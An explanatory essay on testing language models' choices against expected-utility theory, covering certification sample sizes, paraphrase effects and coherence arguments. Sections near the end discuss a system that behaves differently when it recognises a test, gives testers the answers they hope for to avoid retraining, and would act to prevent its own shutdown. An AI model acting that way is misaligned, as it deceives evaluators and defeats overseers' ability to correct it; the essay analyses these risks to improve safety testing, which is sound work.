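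Other behaviour may match the stated preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted the models' refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### Measuring sensitivity to expected utility

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, replaces the pass or fail verdict with a number. The theory he uses is subjective expected utility, in which the agent's own beliefs supply the probabilities. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

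exp(sensitivity × expected utility of the option).

Suppose two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. With a sensitivity of 0, the agent chooses at random. With a sensitivity of 10, it picks the better option 73% of the time, and with a sensitivity of 50, more than 99% of the time. As sensitivity grows without limit, the agent becomes a strict maximiser.

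In simulations with known answers, Helzner recovered the sensitivity well but could infer little about the agent's beliefs and utilities from its choices. Both affect choices only through expected utility, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a middling outcome and a bet that yields either the best or the worst outcome. The agent may think the bet has a 60% chance of success and give the middling outcome a utility of 0.6, but its choices would be the same if both numbers were 0.4.

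Adding lotteries with stated probabilities solves this in principle, because beliefs play no part in those choices and the researcher can estimate utilities from them. But with the same total number of choices, the added lotteries narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1% at realistic sample sizes.

Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now superseded. Each model sorted insurance claims and chose between bets on urns with partly unknown contents, at several temperatures. The data supported an effect of temperature on sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task. The other two results are not good evidence that temperature has no effect there, because raising the temperature must make one-letter answers more random by shrinking every difference in scores. The data may have been too imprecise to show the effect.

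The method's sensitivity estimate assumes that subjective expected utility with logit noise is the right model. A low value could mean that the agent chooses carelessly, or that it consistently follows a different theory. Helzner therefore compares the numbers only within one design and does not rank the two language models by rationality.

### Checking answers without an answer key

Andrews proposes using theorems such as Afriat's to evaluate and train language models. A developer could generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers and calculate how far they depart from a theory. The developer wouldn't need to know which answers are correct. If the answers satisfy conditions that are necessary and sufficient for the theory, no further test of the same answers can reject the theory.

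Beliefs can be tested in the same way. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.4. Someone sells it two bets at prices matching those probabilities, one paying 50 cents if it rains and the other paying 50 cents if it doesn't. The seller collects 55 cents and pays out 50 cents whatever the weather. This guaranteed profit, 5 cents per dollar of the two payouts combined, measures the inconsistency. For choices from budgets, Andrews measures inconsistency by how far the efficiency score falls below 1. A record can score 1 and still violate GARP, but he proves that this has probability zero if the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous range and each choice depends only on its own prices and budget.

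He also reports a 2026 study in which Tak and colleagues tested models directly on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They found widespread violations, but considerably fewer when models reasoned longer before answering. One-letter answers may therefore poorly predict how the same models choose after reasoning. Andrews stresses that consistency does not guarantee good behaviour, since a model can consistently pursue terrible aims.

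### Differences between versions, wordings and domains

In Seror's results, closely related models often got very different verdicts. The p-values for versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash ranged from 0.006 to 0.974, and two versions of GPT-4 had p-values of 0.020 and 0.966. A verdict on one version is therefore weak evidence about another. Some of the variation must be chance, though, since each version answered the questions only once.

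Wording has smaller but noticeable effects on some measures. Buchanan and Foster tried three versions of their prompt on the models with public weights. For Qwen 3 8B, the transitivity score was 0.957 with the original wording, 0.940 with a compact list and 0.901 with neutral synonyms. For the larger Qwen 3 14B, the score for ignoring a worse third option ranged from 0.32 to 0.48. Both models kept a perfect score for preferring higher returns with lower risk. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

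In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, followed in general questions with those they followed in specific scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases and several scenarios. For GPT-4.1, the share of answers that followed a given principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general questions and the scenarios. For Gemini, the average difference was 36 points. They conclude that small changes to a prompt often reverse a model's choice.

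Some of these reversals are consistent. One general question asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and in one scenario a car must hit two people to avoid five. An agent with a stable utility function could answer yes to the first and no to the second. A reversal counts against utility maximisation only if the description changes but the outcomes do not.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) varied the severity of moral dilemmas and the order of presentation. Five models each faced 12 sets of choices. No model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles within every set, though GPT-5.2 came closest, with 10 of 12. Of the 60 sets in total, 36 fitted a ranking, but only 8 did when the model also had to choose the same way at least nine times out of ten on each pair.

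## Whether choices can certify an AI system as a utility maximiser

Suppose a developer wants to convince a regulator that an AI system maximises a coherent utility function, and the only evidence is the system's choices. No finite record of choices could establish this for all lotteries, but one could support the more modest claim that the system violates expected utility less often than a stated rate on problems drawn at random from a stated source. If the test had significance level α, a system with a higher violation rate would be certified with probability at most α.

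The tester also has to decide what counts as one test, because some utility function fits almost any single choice between two lotteries. One test could be a small group of questions whose answers can contradict each other, such as a common-ratio pair. But a system could answer every pair consistently and still follow a different utility function in each. To rule this out, the tester can fit a utility function to a first batch of choices, hold it fixed, and then draw new problems. A new choice is a violation if the fixed function ranks the rejected option higher by more than a set margin. This standard is hard to meet, since even the utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted to language models mispredicted some held-out choices, although some of those may have been near-ties.

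### Why the threshold seems to settle the verdict

A tester can run almost any number of tests on a language model. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the system maximises expected utility apart from slips in at most 0.1% of tests. After 100 tests, one violation is enough to reject this hypothesis at the 10% level, but two are needed at the 5% or 1% level. A system that violates the theory in 2% of tests, 20 times the allowed rate, passes 13% of the time at the 10% level and 40% of the time at the 5% and 1% levels. After 100,000 tests, a system that violates the theory in only 0.2% of tests fails almost every time at all three levels.

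When expected utility is the null hypothesis, a developer who wants a pass can therefore ask few questions, and a critic who wants a fail can ask many. A test of choices may still be able to certify a system if the tester fixes a tolerated rate of violations in advance and, as in an equivalence test, requires evidence that the system's rate is below it.

### How many tests a certificate needs

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the system violates expected utility in at least 1% of tests. If it were true, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent tests would be at most 0.99ⁿ. The tester certifies the system once this number is no greater than α, which requires

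n ≥ ln α / ln 0.99.

The table shows how many tests without a violation the tester needs for this and two other tolerated rates.

| Tolerated rate | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At a tolerated violation rate of 1%, moving from the 5% level to the 1% level requires 160 more questions, which are easy to put to a language model. A flawed system can no longer pass because it was asked few questions, since a test with fewer than 230 cannot certify any system at the 10%, 5% or 1% level. The tester can also decide beforehand to allow one violation, but the test then needs 388, 473 or 662 questions at those three levels.

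The significance level still affects systems that are only slightly better than the tolerated rate. A system with a true rate of 0.5% has a 32% chance of completing 230 tests without a violation, but only a 10% chance of completing 459. A longer test solves this. With 10,000 tests, the tester can allow between about 77 and 86 violations, depending on α. This system would average 50, so it would almost certainly pass at all three levels.

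The tester has to fix the plan before seeing any answers and report every attempt. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level. If the developer can try 20 times with new questions and publish only a success, the chance of at least one pass rises to 64%.

### Paraphrases, repeated samples and the choice of problems

The calculation assumes that each test is an independent draw from the stated source. Repeating one prompt does not produce such draws. At temperature zero, a model usually gives the same answer each time, so 299 repetitions amount to one test. At a higher temperature, the repetitions show how random the answer to that prompt is but give no evidence about other problems.

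Paraphrases have a similar weakness. Suppose a tester writes 30 problems in ten versions each and finds no violation in the 300 answers. If a system that gets one version right always gets the others right, the tester has only 30 independent tests. At the 5% level, these support a violation rate below 9.5%, whereas 300 independent tests would support a rate below 1%.

Paraphrases are more useful within a test. Andrews recommends generating the formal problem first, describing it in several ways and counting any inconsistency between the answers as a violation. A tester could treat each problem with all its descriptions as one test, which the system passes only if all its answers are consistent. This makes each test harder to pass without inflating the number of tests. Andrews also suggests having a second model invent new problems based on where the first one failed. This is a good way to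 find violations, but the new problems are not random draws, so a tester cannot use them to calculate the bound.

The bound also applies only to the violation rate across the whole source of problems. Suppose a system weights probabilities in a way that always violates expected utility when a prize is almost certain, and only then. If such problems make up 0.5% of the source, the system's overall violation rate is 0.5%, and it would pass the test of 10,000 problems. A company might use it to advise on insurance against rare losses, where almost every problem is of this kind and the system would violate expected utility almost every time.

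The tester can reduce this risk by sampling each kind of problem separately. Ten kinds would take 2,990 tests at the 5% level with a tolerated rate of 1% for each. The tester doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if the system has to pass all ten, because a system that exceeds the tolerated rate on one kind has at most a 5% chance of passing that part. But the tester has to think of the kinds in advance. Zhou and Ackerman found that their models' consistent rankings had no clear effect on how well the models wrote, so good results on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

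### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

A certificate can also fail for reasons unrelated to the number of tests. Suppose a trading program pays a cent to swap copper for tin, another to swap tin for zinc, and a third to swap zinc for copper, and then starts again. Each round leaves it with the same metal and three cents less. No utility function over metal and money explains this if more money is better. But if we define utility over whole histories instead, and assign 1 to every history in which the program makes exactly these swaps and 0 to every other, the program maximises utility.

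The same construction works for any behaviour, including random twitching. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the AI researcher Rohin Shah with discussing this point, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when applied to histories of actions. The construction is an extreme version of adding disappointment to the outcomes to make the Allais choices fit expected utility. If the developer may define the outcomes after seeing the behaviour, any system can be certified as a utility maximiser.

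The obvious reply is to restrict what utility may depend on. If the tester announces beforehand that only the final holdings of metal and money count, the trading program fails the test. But a system may reasonably care about how an outcome came about. One that gives up money to keep a promise would look inconsistent to a tester who recorded only the money.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines a formal restriction of this kind. It starts from a utility function u over histories and defines the reward for a step as the amount that the step adds:

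reward = u(history with the step) − u(history without it).

This reward may depend on everything that happened earlier. For it to depend only on the agent's most immediate experience, as in much of reinforcement learning, the agent's preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom in addition to the usual four. This restriction excludes agents that satisfy the four axioms but violate the fifth. But it would not exclude the metal trader, since a reward of 1 for each of the three swaps depends only on the current step. To exclude the trader, the tester also has to rule out rewards for the swaps themselves.

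How a system was trained may help justify one list of outcomes over another. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, points out that reinforcement learning encodes an objective explicitly by scoring an agent's actions with a numerical reward. A developer could argue that the tester should use the outcomes that the reward measured. Yet the trained system may value something else that correlated with reward during training. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, so the developer cannot yet rely on one.

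### Preferences and planning errors

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that we cannot separate what an agent wants from how well it plans by looking at its behaviour alone. To infer a utility function from choices, we have to assume something about how the agent turns its utilities into choices. An agent that maximises u chooses exactly like one that has utilities −u and always picks the option it values least. A program that follows a fixed rule and wants nothing could also make the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because these perverse explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

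This does not undermine a certificate limited to whether the choices fit a utility function, but it matters when someone uses that function to predict what the system will do after an upgrade. In the earlier insurance example, an agent with an r of 0.4 and a γ of 0.7 would pay up to $3.94 for cover. The agent's choices before the upgrade are the same whether the extra weight on the loss is a taste or an error in judging the odds, but a better planner will still pay $3.94 in the first case and at most $1.85 in the second.

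A tester can look for planning errors by making the same problem easier, for instance by supplying the expected payoffs or allowing more time to reason. If the violations disappear, they were probably planning errors. Language models violate the axioms less when they reason longer, which suggests that some of their violations are such errors. But this inference assumes that the help improves planning without changing preferences, which the tester cannot confirm from the choices. Evidence about the system's training or internal computations might support the assumption.

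### If the system can recognise a test

A system that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently when tested. Suppose it never violates expected utility when it recognises a test, but otherwise violates it at some rate d. If it fails to recognise one test in ten, its violation rate during testing is d/10. After 299 tests without a violation, the tester can conclude at the 5% level that d/10 is below 1%, so d is below 10%. If the system recognises every test, no number of tests can put a limit on d. The tester usually doesn't know how often the system recognises tests.

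Testers can respond by hiding test problems in ordinary work or by analysing records of real use. Hidden problems help only if the system does not recognise them as tests, and a more capable system may recognise them more often. Revealed-preference tests require at least a list of the options, but with records of real use the tester often does not know which options the system considered or how likely it thought each outcome was.

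An AI system can act differently when it is being tested without violating any axiom of expected utility. Testing changes the consequences of an action, since a bad answer may lead the developer to retrain the system. If a system assigns high utility to staying in use, it may maximise expected utility by giving testers the answers they hope for. A certificate based on those answers would be correct about the system's coherence, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the system's ordinary behaviour.

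### Whether capable agents should satisfy the axioms

Some writers on AI safety think that sufficiently capable systems will look like expected-utility maximisers whatever their developers do. The best-known defender of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who set it out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), written for the explanatory website Arbital. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* illustrates the idea with an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis going round in a circle. More generally, on this view, an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ranking must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would leave it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. A capable agent would notice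 the waste and stop, or training would remove it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem supports the general claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch-book arguments concern guaranteed losses, like the one from the earlier bets on rain, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

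The dispute is mainly about completeness. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argued for all four axioms using "money pumps", sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off. Thornley points out that the arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap between two options, meaning it neither prefers one of them nor is indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg would make an indifferent agent prefer the egg, but an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference.

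Thornley argues that an agent with a gap in its preferences can avoid every money pump for completeness by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose the agent can keep the egg and a dollar, but gives them up for a choice between the album and the egg alone. It has no preference between these two, so without the policy it might take the egg and end up a dollar poorer, though its preferences don't force it to. Under the policy it takes the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices, the policy never requires it to act against its preferences.

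*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen formalised a similar rule in 2023. It also argues against expecting expected-utility maximisation in practice, because calculating the best action is often intractable and the benefits may not justify the effort. *Math for AI safety* similarly criticises the classical theory for assuming unlimited computing power.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's view can keep its prediction without relying on the theorem. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still pressure towards coherence, and AI Impacts agrees that some exists. An agent that wastes resources has a reason to change, and developers have a reason to replace it. A critic of *There are no coherence theorems* challenged Thornley to describe a highly capable and useful system with incomplete preferences that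 did not seem foolish. Thornley replied that he was working on it.

Thornley seems right about the theorems, which also weakens the prediction. Pressure against waste favours any policy that avoids waste, and his does so without complete preferences. The pressure also depends on what developers reward. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that coherence arguments do not apply to systems that treat certain acts as forbidden whatever the benefit, if the training reward responds to the acts as well as their results.

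A tester could look for Thornley's policy by having the system choose between the album and the egg, sometimes as a fresh choice and sometimes after it has turned down the egg plus a dollar. An agent with a gap in its preferences might take the egg in the fresh choice but never after turning down the egg plus a dollar. If only final possessions count as outcomes, this pattern violates expected utility, although the agent loses nothing by it.

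A gap is harder to distinguish from noise in simple choices. If an indifferent but noisy agent picks the egg 50% of the time, adding a dollar to the egg might raise this to 55%, while an agent with a gap might stay at 50%. Telling the two agents apart with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 1,600 answers to each question. That many answers are easy to collect from a language model, provided they are independent.

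Even a clear violation of expected utility does not show which axiom the agent rejects. Helzner notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the Allais choices by dropping the assumption that people can compare all options, while keeping independence. If Levi's or Thornley's account correctly describes a capable system, that system could fail the test without being defective. If Yudkowsky is right, a sufficiently capable system will pass any test that people can devise, and a pass would tell them little new.

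### What a certificate would tell us about safety

A certificate of coherence alone would not show that a system is safe, because a coherent system can still have terrible aims. It would provide some protection against exploitation by others. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Chadwick and colleagues constructed bets and trades that could extract money from language models with inconsistent probabilities or preferences. A system with few such inconsistencies would be harder to exploit this way, at least in the kinds of trade the tester had sampled.

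A certificate for a particular utility function, fixed before the test, would be more useful because people could inspect the function and predict most of the system's choices on similar problems. But the bound counts a violation that wastes a cent the same as one that causes a disaster. With a violation rate just below 1%, a system that makes a million decisions a day could depart from the function almost 10,000 times. A developer concerned about rare disasters would need to test for them directly, or limit the total harm from violations instead of their number.

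A true expected-utility maximiser may be harder to shut down than some alternatives. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Thornley, who assumed, among other things, that an agent has transitive preferences that do not depend on the available options, satisfies a weakened independence axiom and plans by reasoning backwards from later choices. Under these conditions, an agent that thinks it can do more good by staying in operation will choose to prevent its shutdown. Expected-utility maximisers can easily meet the conditions, so certifying a system as one might be a reason to look more closely at what it values about staying on.

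*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes systems that deliberately violate the standard axioms. Some would have a lexicographic utility, which ranks options by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties. Such a system could prioritise allowing shutdown over task success. It would violate the continuity axiom, because no improvement at the task could compensate for even a tiny increase in the risk that it blocks a shutdown.

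If every choice in a finite test involves differences in risk greater than one in a million, the test cannot distinguish this lexicographic system from an expected-utility maximiser that values allowing shutdown a million times as much as completing its task. Both make the same choices, so both are certified. But the maximiser would accept an extra one-in-ten-million risk of blocking a shutdown in exchange for certain success at the task, and the lexicographic system would refuse.
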